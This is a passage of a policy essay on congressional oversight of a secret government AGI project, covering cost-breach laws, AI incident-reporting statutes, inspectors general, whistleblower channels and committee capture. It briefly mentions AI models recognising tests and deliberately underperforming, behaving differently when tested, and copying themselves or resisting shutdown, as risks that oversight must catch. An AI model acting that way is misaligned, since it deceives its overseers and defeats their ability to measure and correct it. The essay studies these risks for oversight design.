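The U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* was amended slightly in December 2025 and still contained this presumption in April 2026.

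In practice the Secretary nearly always certifies. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach by Sentinel, its new nuclear missile. The Department of Defense later put the programme's cost at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, and certified that it should continue. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, uses such cases to argue that the law fails. Its *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* counts four terminations among 37 programmes with breaches since 2007, while its *How Congress Can Improve Oversight of Weapons Programs* counts one among 24 critical breaches. The second count is fairer because the 37 include 13 smaller breaches that carry no presumption of termination.

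The law did have some effect on Sentinel, as the certifying official withdrew the missile's approval to enter engineering development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. This suggests that, for an AGI project, a presumption would force officials to sign a justification and perhaps change the plan, but would seldom end the work. Certification alone is therefore unlikely to give members a reliable way to slow or stop the project.

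According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Congress added the comparison with the original baseline to the cost rules because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by resetting the current baseline. An AI project could do the same by rewriting its tests after each new model, so it should also have to report results against the original tests. A trigger can also go off for the wrong reason. Some cost breaches occurred because the Pentagon bought fewer units, which raised the cost of each one. Legislators would learn to ignore an AI trigger that produced many such alarms.

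The ordinary Act might not cover a secret AGI project, because its definition of a major programme excludes "a highly sensitive classified program". Intelligence agencies have a parallel rule in the U.S. Code, *Critical cost growth in major systems*, which requires the director of national intelligence to cancel a system after critical cost growth unless he certifies it within 90 days. The certification can be classified, so a secret project can still be subject to a presumption of termination. But the director can waive much of the process once the agency has spent 90% of the planned cost, which is when a troubled programme is hardest to stop.

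### What private developers already owe

Some private developers already have reporting duties, mostly triggered by incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest of these developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Both states can fine a developer that fails to report.

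The federal FRONTIER Act would replace much of this. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would base obligations on what a system can do. Companies training the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the wider package as a draft with Lori Trahan, whose office said it would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

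Congress wouldn't learn about a secret government project from any of these measures. States generally can't regulate federal operations without Congress's consent, and a contractor couldn't lawfully send classified test results to an uncleared state office. The FRONTIER Act's duties, as Saxena describes them, apply to companies, so they might not cover a laboratory that the government had taken over.

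### Twenty-seven days or two

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of trigger matters. The company's safety rules define a "Critical" level of cyber ability, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September.

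Legislators would have had two days of warning before the release if notice had been required when the threshold crossing was confirmed, and 27 days if it had been required when the crossing was suspected. These figures assume instant notice. The table applies four deadlines from existing laws to the same dates, although those laws set the deadlines for other events.

| Time allowed for notice | Clock starts at suspicion, 7 August | Clock starts at confirmation, 1 September |
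|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (military operations) | 25 days before release | Day of release |
| 72 hours (New York) | 24 days before release | 1 day after release |
| 15 days (California) | 12 days before release | 13 days after release |
| 45 days (Nunn-McCurdy) | 18 days after release | 43 days after release |

If the duty to notify starts when a capability is confirmed, notice could come after release even under the shortest deadline. Slow reporting can also reduce the benefit of an early trigger. OpenAI took weeks to report a breach of a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. If officials had waited three weeks to report after first suspecting Astra's abilities, they would have given six days' warning instead of 27.

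Congress would have a harder time learning that a secret project had crossed a threshold than it would in this example. OpenAI announced its suspicion publicly, though its staff may have had doubts before 7 August that they didn't announce. OpenAI also had a release date, whereas a classified system might never have one. The dangerous step could be when the project starts using the model for its own research, which could happen the day after training ends or even earlier. A duty to give notice before release would not cover that step.

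### When the tests stop working

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" also points to a wider problem, which is that tests are becoming less able to measure the strongest models. The research nonprofit METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. If a statute had set its threshold at 40 hours on those tasks, nobody could have shown reliably that a model had crossed it.

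A model's test score can depend as much on how testers run the model as on the model itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on its test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A notice requirement set at 80% would have applied only to the second score, so an official who wanted to avoid giving notice could have chosen the standard software.

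Tests may also understate a model's ability. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested, and warns that they may then underperform. She wants reporting thresholds set well below the level of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and wants thresholds to be very cautious until the science improves.

The best remedy is to put the burden of proof on the project. Officials would have to notify Congress when a system crossed a threshold, and also when they could no longer show that it was below one. If every new model passed a test, officials would then have to give notice instead of leaving a gap in the record. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that clear evidence that reliable testing won't mature in time should be enough to halt work on more capable models. Requiring notice is a much smaller demand, and officials could meet it without first agreeing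 on how dangerous the system was.

### A model clause

A statute could express the duty in plain words like these:

1. This duty covers every advanced AI system that the government owns, directs or controls, whatever the project's name. It binds the project's director and every contractor that trains, tests or runs the system.
2. The director must give notice when:
   - a responsible person has reasonable grounds to suspect that the system has a listed ability, or the project can no longer show that it lacks one;
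   - the project has doubled the system's effective compute since the last notice;
   - the project plans to give the system access to weapons, outside networks or the means of changing its own training;
   - the system acts outside its instructions, or anyone steals or secretly alters its weights;
   - ninety days have passed since the last notice.
3. The listed abilities are doing most AI research without human help, breaking into well-defended computer networks, helping a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, and copying itself or resisting shutdown.
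4. The director, the head of testing, the head of security and each member of the safety board are responsible persons. Any of them may start the clock by recording a suspicion. The director may add a disagreement but may not hold back the notice.
5. The first notice is due within 48 hours and a full report within 14 days. Notice of new access is due 30 days before the access begins.
6. The notice goes at the same moment to designated members of both parties in both chambers and to their cleared staff. The President may limit it to the Gang of Eight for 14 days if he gives written reasons and tells the other designated members that a limited notice exists.
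7. The full report must include the raw test records, the way testers ran the system, its present access, the names of those who can direct it, and any dissent.
8. From the moment a responsible person records a suspected ability or an incident, the project may not train the system further or widen its access. The pause ends when the recipients have had the full report for ten days, together with the director's signed statement, with evidence, that continuing is safe. Work to secure or shut down the system may continue.
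9. If any notice or report is late, nobody may spend public or private money on training the system or widening its access until it arrives.
10. The director must tell the recipients 14 days before changing a test or threshold, and must keep reporting results on the original tests.

Most of these items have precedents. The deadline in item 5 and the 14-day warning in item 10 come from the military rules. The Pentagon must already give the defense committees that warning when it changes its notification procedures. Items 8 and 9 adapt Nunn-McCurdy but take effect sooner, because an AI system could keep improving during a 60-day review, whereas a missile programme would produce few new missiles in that time. The pause would take effect under the statute itself, without a vote in Congress.

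Supporters of a fast project would object most to item 8, since a nervous tester could stop training for more than three weeks. The director could shorten the pause by sending the full report early. If it went out on the second day, training could resume on the twelfth. Congress could also drop the pause and keep the notice. Requiring notice when a crossing is only suspected would also produce false alarms. If three suspicions in four proved wrong, legislators would read four notices for every real crossing. That burden is tolerable if both the notices and the list of abilities stay short.

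Item 4 is the weakest part because the clock starts only when somebody writes down a suspicion. Managers could discourage testers from doing so, or discuss suspicions only in person. The statute should therefore make it an offence to punish or obstruct a responsible person who records a suspicion, and let an inspector general compare the notices with the laboratory's logs.

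## Inspectors general and insiders as sources for Congress

A duty to notify Congress achieves little if a project's leaders keep quiet and nobody below them writes down a suspicion. Congress would then depend on insiders willing to talk and on someone able to check their story. In most agencies, the inspector general can do that checking. This investigator works inside the agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general can open inquiries on their own, read the agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors.

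The CIA had no independent inspector general until 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress created the post because it thought the agency had shown little inclination to examine its own part in the Iran-Contra affair. The inspector general must keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of significant problems and of progress in fixing them. The CIA's director has a similar duty, but the inspector general gives the committees a second source inside the agency who, unlike the director, is not responsible for the success of its programmes.

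### How a report reaches Congress

Routine findings by inspectors general can take months to reach Congress. The Inspector General Act, as reproduced in HUD OIG's *Public Law 95-42 as Amended* (2019), requires inspectors general to report by 30 April on the six months ending 31 March, and by 31 October on the six months ending 30 September. The reports must describe significant problems and recommend corrections. The agency head then has 30 days to send each report to Congress with comments. A problem discovered on 1 April could therefore reach Congress on 30 November, eight months later.

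An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the agency head, who must pass the report to the relevant committees within seven calendar days, according to the text of the Act at OpenJurist. Inspectors seldom send these reports, known as "seven-day letters". Much of their value comes from the threat of sending one, because an agency head who knows that a letter is coming has a reason to fix the problem first.

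Intelligence employees have their own route for an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant abuse in an intelligence activity, and also a false statement to Congress about one, but it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) opens the route to contractors' employees, and the current U.S. Code includes former employees and contractors if the complaint relates to their time in the job. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, a summary of the law, sets out the steps:

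1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general. For the National Security Agency and three other defence agencies, this can be the Pentagon's.
2. The inspector has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the agency head with that decision.
3. The head has seven calendar days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector doesn't find it credible, or doesn't pass it on properly, the employee may contact the committees directly, but only after warning the agency head through the inspector and following security rules.

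A credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days. If it doesn't, the employee can't ask a court to review what the inspector general or the agency head did.

An engineer on an AGI project might not qualify, because training a model for scientific research in an Energy Department laboratory may not be an intelligence activity, however secret it is. The exclusion for policy disagreements is also a problem. If an engineer warned that training had become too dangerous, the project's lawyers could call the warning a difference of opinion about how much risk the country should accept.

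### Where officials can stop an inquiry

The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter forbids agency heads to prevent an inspector from starting or finishing an investigation, but the departments most likely to host an AGI project are exceptions. Section 408 of title 5 lets the Secretary of Defense stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A secret AGI programme would fit the last category almost by definition. The inspector must tell Congress within 30 days that the Secretary has used this power, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give reasons. The CIA's director and the director of national intelligence have similar powers over their own inspectors, but must give their reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days.

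The Energy Secretary's power is narrower. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary may deny the inspector general access to certain restricted nuclear information and intelligence, but must give written reasons within seven days. The inspector general then informs Congress. AI test results don't clearly fall into either category, so legislators who want an inspector general to see them have a reason to prefer an Energy Department laboratory to a Pentagon one.

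Officials may rarely use such powers. In a letter in early 2026 about threats to the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, Senator Tammy Duckworth called that department's version "never used" and said she would ask Congress to repeal or limit it. An unused power can still discourage an inspector from opening an inquiry that he expects officials to halt. Because a formal halt would alert the committees that there was something to investigate, an official with a secret to protect may simply withhold the records instead. If an inspector reports such a refusal to the agency head and still lacks the records 30 days later, the U.S. Code requires him to notify Congress.

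The President can also remove the inspector general without cause, but must send both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. Since 2022, those reasons have had to be detailed and specific to the case.

### What Congress received, and how late

An inspector general can uncover what officials leave out of briefings, as the CIA's interrogation programme shows. John Helgerson, the agency's inspector general, began a review in January 2003 after a senior official passed on allegations of unauthorised methods and other employees raised concerns about human rights. His staff read the cables and logs and watched the videotapes that the agency later destroyed. He reported in May 2004 that officers had used methods the Justice Department had not approved, and had waterboarded one prisoner at least 83 times and another 183 times.

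The Senate Intelligence Committee's two leaders received the report in June 2004. The other members had to wait until September 2006, and the public saw a substantial part of it only in August 2009. Helgerson had finished the report within about 16 months, and the limits on briefings caused most of the delay after that.

In the 2019 Ukraine case, the complaint reached the committees 23 days late. An intelligence employee complained on 12 August that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire should have passed it to the committees by 2 September. He instead consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that the President's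 conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September. Congress later widened the definition of an urgent concern.

The complaint helped start Trump's first impeachment (Associated Press, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, 2026). In April 2020 Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson and put him on leave at once, so the 30 days' notice gave Atkinson no more time to work. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accuses Atkinson of relying on biased, second-hand witnesses. This is a partisan account from the office that had held the complaint back. The complainant's knowledge was second-hand, but the White House record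 of the call confirmed that Trump had asked for the investigation. An engineer who hears about a concealed test from a colleague would be in the same position, and an inspector with access to the logs could determine whether the test took place and was concealed.

### A complaint held for 257 days

The next dispute, over a complaint concerning Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, lasted much longer. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* dates the complaint to 21 May 2025, although the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026) say their client filed a one-page version in mid-April. The complaint alleged that somebody had restricted distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and that an agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime, both for political purposes.

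*Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes how the inspector general handled the complaint. Tamara Johnson, then acting inspector general, first decided that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true. On 9 June she found that the allegation about the report did not appear credible and that she could not assess the other. The complainant could still go directly to the intelligence committees, but first needed security guidance from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's office asked for that guidance at least once a month. In December Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, raised the matter with Gabbard, who said that nobody had told her about it.

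Gabbard gave her approval on 30 January 2026. Fox took the complaint to the Gang of Eight on 2 February, 257 days after it was filed in May, as news of it was breaking. The leaders had to read it and hand it back. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026), the copy was heavily redacted, and Gabbard's office cited executive privilege in refusing to show the leaders the underlying intelligence report. By 24 February the complainant still had no guidance on how to meet the committees. The statutory language that Warner and Representative Jim Himes quoted in their letter requires the director to provide this guidance but sets no deadline.

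Gabbard's general counsel also warned the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material while briefing members of Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Such a warning could discourage an engineer who is considering a complaint.

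Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said security rules required the inspector general to keep it in a safe because the whistleblower had included highly sensitive intelligence. Fox wrote that he probably would not have called the complaint urgent himself, and PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* says he sent it out of respect for his predecessor's decision. The House committee's Republican chairman agreed that it wasn't credible.

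So the delay may have done Congress little harm here, though its leaders had little way to know without the underlying report. The procedure is more worrying because it let the accused person's office control when the complaint could go forward. Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, now also leads the Super Intelligence Force, and a complaint about secret AI work might have to go through his office.

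### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025) reports that they received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and that all but two of the cabinet agencies lost their inspectors. Trump had given Congress neither 30 days' notice nor specific reasons. Eight of the 17 sued, including the Pentagon's inspector, Robert Storch.

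At a hearing in March, a government lawyer conceded that the President had not complied with the notice requirement but argued that the dismissals were valid anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump probably 'violated the law' when he fired independent watchdogs, judge says*. On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. She reasoned that they had not shown irreparable harm and that the President could have sent Congress the notice and removed them again a month later.

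Reyes postponed the claim for back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Government Executive, 2025). The Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, so the inspectors may still win back pay.

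The notice rule was meant to give Congress a month to object while the inspector was still in office. After Reyes's ruling, a President who ignores the rule risks a reprimand and perhaps liability for back pay. Katz and Alms (2026) reported in August, in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, that cancelled reports, deleted web pages and the mass dismissals had reduced oversight across the government. Legislators therefore can't assume that a secret project has no problems because an existing inspector hasn't reported any.

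### Which inspector an AGI project should have

An existing inspector general could start immediately because the office already has cleared investigators and secure facilities. But if the Energy Department and the Pentagon shared the project, several inspectors general would oversee it, each seeing only one part, and the Secretary of Defense could halt inquiries by at least one of them.

A special inspector general would avoid those problems. The best model is the office Congress created in 2008 to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan. It tracked money through the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID, and reported to Congress every quarter. Its statute barred officials at all three agencies from blocking an audit, but the State Department and USAID still withheld records for a time after the American withdrawal in 2021. Such offices are temporary. The one for Iraq closed on 30 September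 2013, according to the U.S. Code, and the Afghan one closed in January 2026. An AGI inspector general's mandate should last as long as the project.

The President would choose this inspector and could remove him, so some legislators might want Congress to make the appointment instead. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) stops Congress from choosing a safety board, but it lets Congress appoint officials whose powers are investigative and informative, of the kind Congress could give to one of its own committees. An inspector chosen by Congress could therefore ask questions and write reports, but he could not enforce the law or order a pause in training. The executive would treat him as an outsider and resist giving him a permanent place inside the laboratory, and he would do much the same work as Congress's own technical experts.

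A court could make the appointment instead. The Constitution lets Congress authorize courts to appoint "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and the Supreme Court upheld that method for independent prosecutors in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether the President can directly remove such officers. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York held that Congress may still regulate their removal, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. That case concerned a career prosecutor, and higher courts may disagree, so Congress shouldn't let its only inside source depend on courts upholding limits on removal.

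A special inspector nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate is the safest choice, provided that the statute gives the President less to gain by removing the inspector. After a removal, a career deputy should take over automatically and continue every open inquiry. The statute should also bar the project from spending money to widen the system's access until the departing inspector has testified to the designated members in closed session. The President could still dismiss anyone, since the condition would restrict the project's spending, which Congress controls. But a President might call it an indirect limit on removal, and courts haven't tested a condition like it.

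### What the inspector would need to see

An inspector who knows only how to audit contracts would learn what the project spent on chips and little about what the model could do. A special inspector would need engineers of his own, and the statute should guarantee them:

- read-only access to training, testing and security logs, with copies that the project can't alter;
- the record of who can instruct the system and what permissions it holds;
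- a secure copy of each major model, with enough computing power to test it independently;
- the right to interview any employee or contractor without a manager present;
- admission to every compartment the project uses, without needing the director's consent.

An inspector general needn't rerun every test to detect false reporting. Suppose the project falsified 20 of the 400 test results it reported. If the inspector reruns 20 tests chosen at random, he has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false result, and if he reruns 60, the chance is about 96%. This assumes that a rerun exposes the falsehood, which it might not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It also assumes that the inspector chooses the sample, since officials would steer him towards the genuine results.

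### How an engineer could report

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel, open to government staff and contractors, for problems that won't appear in logs, such as a manager telling a tester to stop writing things down. Some agencies' channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection. She prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for technical disagreements, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examines the dispute and the objector can appeal. Because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, a surrogate could argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous.

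Her plan keeps the dispute inside the project, so Congress needs a way to hear of it. The panel could copy each dissent to the special inspector on the day it arrives, and the inspector could send it to the designated members if the panel hadn't resolved it within, say, 14 days. The Gabbard dispute suggests that every worker should also receive, on the day they join the project, written instructions for contacting those members securely. Nobody would then have to ask the accused official for guidance, and no official could delay a complaint by failing to provide it.

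Legal protection for engineers is patchy. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a 2013 law shields contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. The law also excludes intelligence agencies' contractors, who depend on separate rules. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, says it is "untested" whether existing protections cover dissent channels, so a statute should say that they do. The statute should also cover security clearances. Officials may not lawfully revoke a clearance as punishment, but courts seldom review such decisions, and an engineer without a clearance can't do the job.

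The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would only partly help insiders inform Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a House version. It would let workers at AI companies seek reinstatement and back pay if their employers punished them for reporting security weaknesses, legal violations or serious dangers. Congress is not publicly known to have enacted it, and like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless enacted by then. The bill could protect an engineer whose company worked on the project, but it would not authorize that engineer to discuss classified results with a member of Congress. Because it is aimed at private companies, it might not cover the government's own scientists.

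## Whether a small cleared committee can stay independent

Warnings from insiders and inspectors help only if legislators are willing to act on them. After years of working closely with a secret project, members of a small committee may want it to succeed more than they want to find its faults. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation that suits them. In 1949 the sociologist Philip Selznick described a related process, co-optation, in which an organisation protects itself by giving possible opponents a share in its decisions. Both can happen to a committee even if nobody bribes its members or lies to them.

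### How secrecy makes capture easier

A committee overseeing a secret laboratory gets nearly all its facts from the laboratory, whereas a committee on farm policy can compare an agriculture department's claims with what farmers, universities and newspapers report. The laboratory also supplies its overseers' ideas about which risks are normal and which options are realistic. If officials spend an hour on a model's new abilities and five minutes on a failed safety test, members will probably remember the abilities.

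Secrecy also keeps critics out of closed hearings. People who think a project is a mistake seldom apply to work on it, and they can't attend these hearings without a clearance. Members may therefore hear witnesses argue about which training method is better without ever hearing anyone argue that the project should stop.

Some members volunteer for a committee because their districts gain from the programmes it oversees. An AGI project would bring construction work, power stations and laboratory jobs, so legislators from host states would have the most reason to want a seat. This is only a tendency. When the political scientist Keith Krehbiel compared House committees with the full chamber in 1990, he found fewer committees dominated by enthusiasts for their programmes than the theory of self-selection predicted.

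Access to secrets can also feel like a privilege. It gives a member standing among colleagues who lack it, and officials have some choice in how much they share. A member who asks hostile questions may keep the legal right to formal briefings but lose the frank conversations afterwards.

Finally, a committee member who is briefed on a decision shares the blame for it. A member who hears about a dangerous test and says nothing will find it awkward to condemn the test a year later. Officials can point to the briefing, as the CIA did in its dispute with Nancy Pelosi over waterboarding.

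### The atomic committee's sense of mission

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best test of these ideas, because for thirty years it oversaw a largely secret subject almost alone. Green and Rosenthal, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, thought the committee's essence was its "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more atomic weapons and more atomic power. In the early years they usually defended the Atomic Energy Commission against other legislators, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to win a budget compromise the commission could accept. They also refused to accept the President's spending ceilings as a reason to go without a reactor they wanted.

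*Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls the relationship between the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission "symbiotic". The commission had no other committee to turn to if this one opposed it, and the committee needed the commission to build reactors. When critics began to complain in the mid-1960s that the committee's oversight was careless, the two drew closer to defend themselves.

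People also moved between the commission and the committee that oversaw it. Representative Craig Hosmer, the committee's senior Republican in the 1960s, had worked as a lawyer at Los Alamos, and James Ramey ran the committee's staff before he became one of the five commissioners. In 1960 Hosmer complained that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. When Senator Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

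Some evidence suggests that members came from places that gained from the programme. The seven plants and laboratories that Walker names and the reactor testing station in Idaho were spread across eight states. Those states held 16 of the Senate's 100 seats but supplied four of the committee's nine senators in 1959 and 1960. This doesn't prove that local jobs influenced anyone's vote, and Green and Rosenthal found that geography seldom divided the committee. But if most members wanted the programme to grow, they would have had little to disagree about.

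### Fallout, radiation and reactor cooling

The committee did better on radioactive fallout from weapons tests than this history suggests. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957) announced two weeks of public hearings, chaired by Representative Chet Holifield and open to witnesses from the public as well as invited experts. The printed record filled 2,216 pages. The questioning was mostly friendly, but the hearings brought out many facts about nuclear weapons and a scientific dispute over whether small doses of radiation were harmless. Scientists outside the government could measure fallout in rain and milk, so the committee didn't depend entirely on the Atomic Energy Commission's figures.

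By 1969 the public was worried about radiation from power stations, and the committee held hearings again. According to Walker, a committee aide wrote that the hearings had "un-announced objectives", including showing that federal agencies regulated nuclear power cautiously. Hosmer asked a commissioner why the limits on radiation could not be stricter if they already left such a large margin of safety. He gave up after getting no satisfactory answer. Another aide complained that the hearings had become "a whitewash for AEC".

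Then, on 20 February 1970, the commission itself voted four to one to set stricter targets for the radiation that a member of the public could receive from a plant. The targets were between 1% and 6% of the existing limits, depending on whether the radiation escaped in water or gas. Hosmer and Holifield seemed willing to accept them until their staff objected that the targets would become requirements. On 26 February Holifield told the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, that it "would be letting the Joint Committee down" after the committee had worked so hard to defend the old standards. He warned that if the commission went ahead, it would lose his support in Congress.

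The commission removed the numbers and told plants only to keep releases "as low as practicable". The committee had a respectable argument against lower limits, since one commissioner also insisted there was no scientific case for them, and existing plants already released far less than the old limits allowed. But Holifield's complaint was about loyalty, because he had publicly vouched for the old limits and would have looked foolish if the commission had abandoned them a few months later.

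Failed safety tests soon afterwards show how much depended on outsiders. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system is supposed to flood the core before it melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in November and December 1970, escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the break. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), an account from the early 1970s later posted by Princeton University, describes what followed. In early May 1971 Seaborg wrote to Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, that a review of emergency cooling would delay reactor licences. On 13 May officials asked the committee for more money for safety research, and one acknowledged that the test results were causing concern. By 29 June the commission had adopted interim rules that every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet.

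The committee therefore knew about the problem by May, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made it a national issue in July. The Union had heard about the tests from a citizens' organisation in Chicago. The Union's organiser, Dan Ford, was an economics graduate in his twenties, and its main technical expert, the physicist Henry Kendall, later admitted that he had not been sure how the two main types of commercial reactor differed. Both big television networks reported the group's findings the evening of its press conference. When Ford and his colleagues visited the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory that November, they found that its safety researchers shared many of their doubts.

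Information about civilian reactor safety was open enough for a determined outsider to learn about a failed test. In a classified AGI project, the equivalent results would be secret, and researchers who doubted them couldn't lawfully discuss them with an outsider like Ford.

### Who captured whom

Admirers of the committee dispute that it was captured, pointing to its conflicts with Lewis Strauss. The committee fought him for years over information he wanted to withhold. In 1956, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore tried to make the commission build six reactors of different designs, although Strauss preferred to leave the work to private companies.

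"Capture" is a misleading description of what went wrong. In 1970 the officials wanted tighter limits and the legislators stopped them, so the committee was clearly independent of the commission, but both were committed to the same goal. Many members probably arrived with that goal, since they had ordinary reasons to believe in atomic energy, such as fear of the Soviet Union and hopes of cheap power. A committee for an AGI project could likewise obtain every document it asked for and use what it learned to demand faster progress.

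Congress dismantled the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in stages. In the autumn of 1974 President Ford signed a law replacing the Atomic Energy Commission with one agency for regulation and another for research and development. That October the House assigned its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear programmes. A bill that reached the President in November required the joint committee's members to report to their own chambers every year, and the Atomic Energy Commission told the White House it had no objection. In January 1977 House Democrats stripped the committee of its power over legislation. Congress then abolished it through *Public Law 95-110* (1977), which the Senate passed on 31 March. Both chambers agreed on the final text on 5 August, and it became law on 20 September. The law required agencies to keep every committee with jurisdiction over nuclear energy "fully and currently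 informed", and required committees to pay for any agency staff they borrowed.

People wanted the committee gone for different reasons. Common Cause, an open-government group, called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in a 38-page report in 1976. *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*, a summary from the time, says Common Cause also objected to the committee's power to draft legislation and thought it might be unconstitutional. Liberals in the House wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) notes that each chamber wanted back the authority it had given to joint committees, and quotes a senior Republican aide who doubted that this one had ever been "that effective". The abolition is therefore weak evidence of capture. The radiation dispute of 1970 is much better evidence because it shows the committee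 overruling officials who wanted more caution.

### The CIA's search of Senate files

A committee may think independently and still rely on the agency it oversees for office space and computers. When the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation programme in 2009, its staff had to read the documents in a CIA building. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) states that the agency installed the computer network there in June 2009 and ran it. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the CIA for its records of the affair, the network included a drive for the Senate staff's own work, which the CIA had promised only they could open.

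In January 2014 CIA officers searched that drive because they suspected that the investigators had obtained an internal review the agency hadn't meant to give them. The director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search that month but later denied that it had been improper. *CIA director reverses himself on Senate spying* (2014) reports that the agency's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. After Brennan ordered a halt, the agency's security office still reviewed Senate staff's emails. The CIA's *Redacted December 2014 Agency Accountability Board Report* (2014) repeats the inspector general's finding that three of the five had shown a "lack of candor" when first interviewed.

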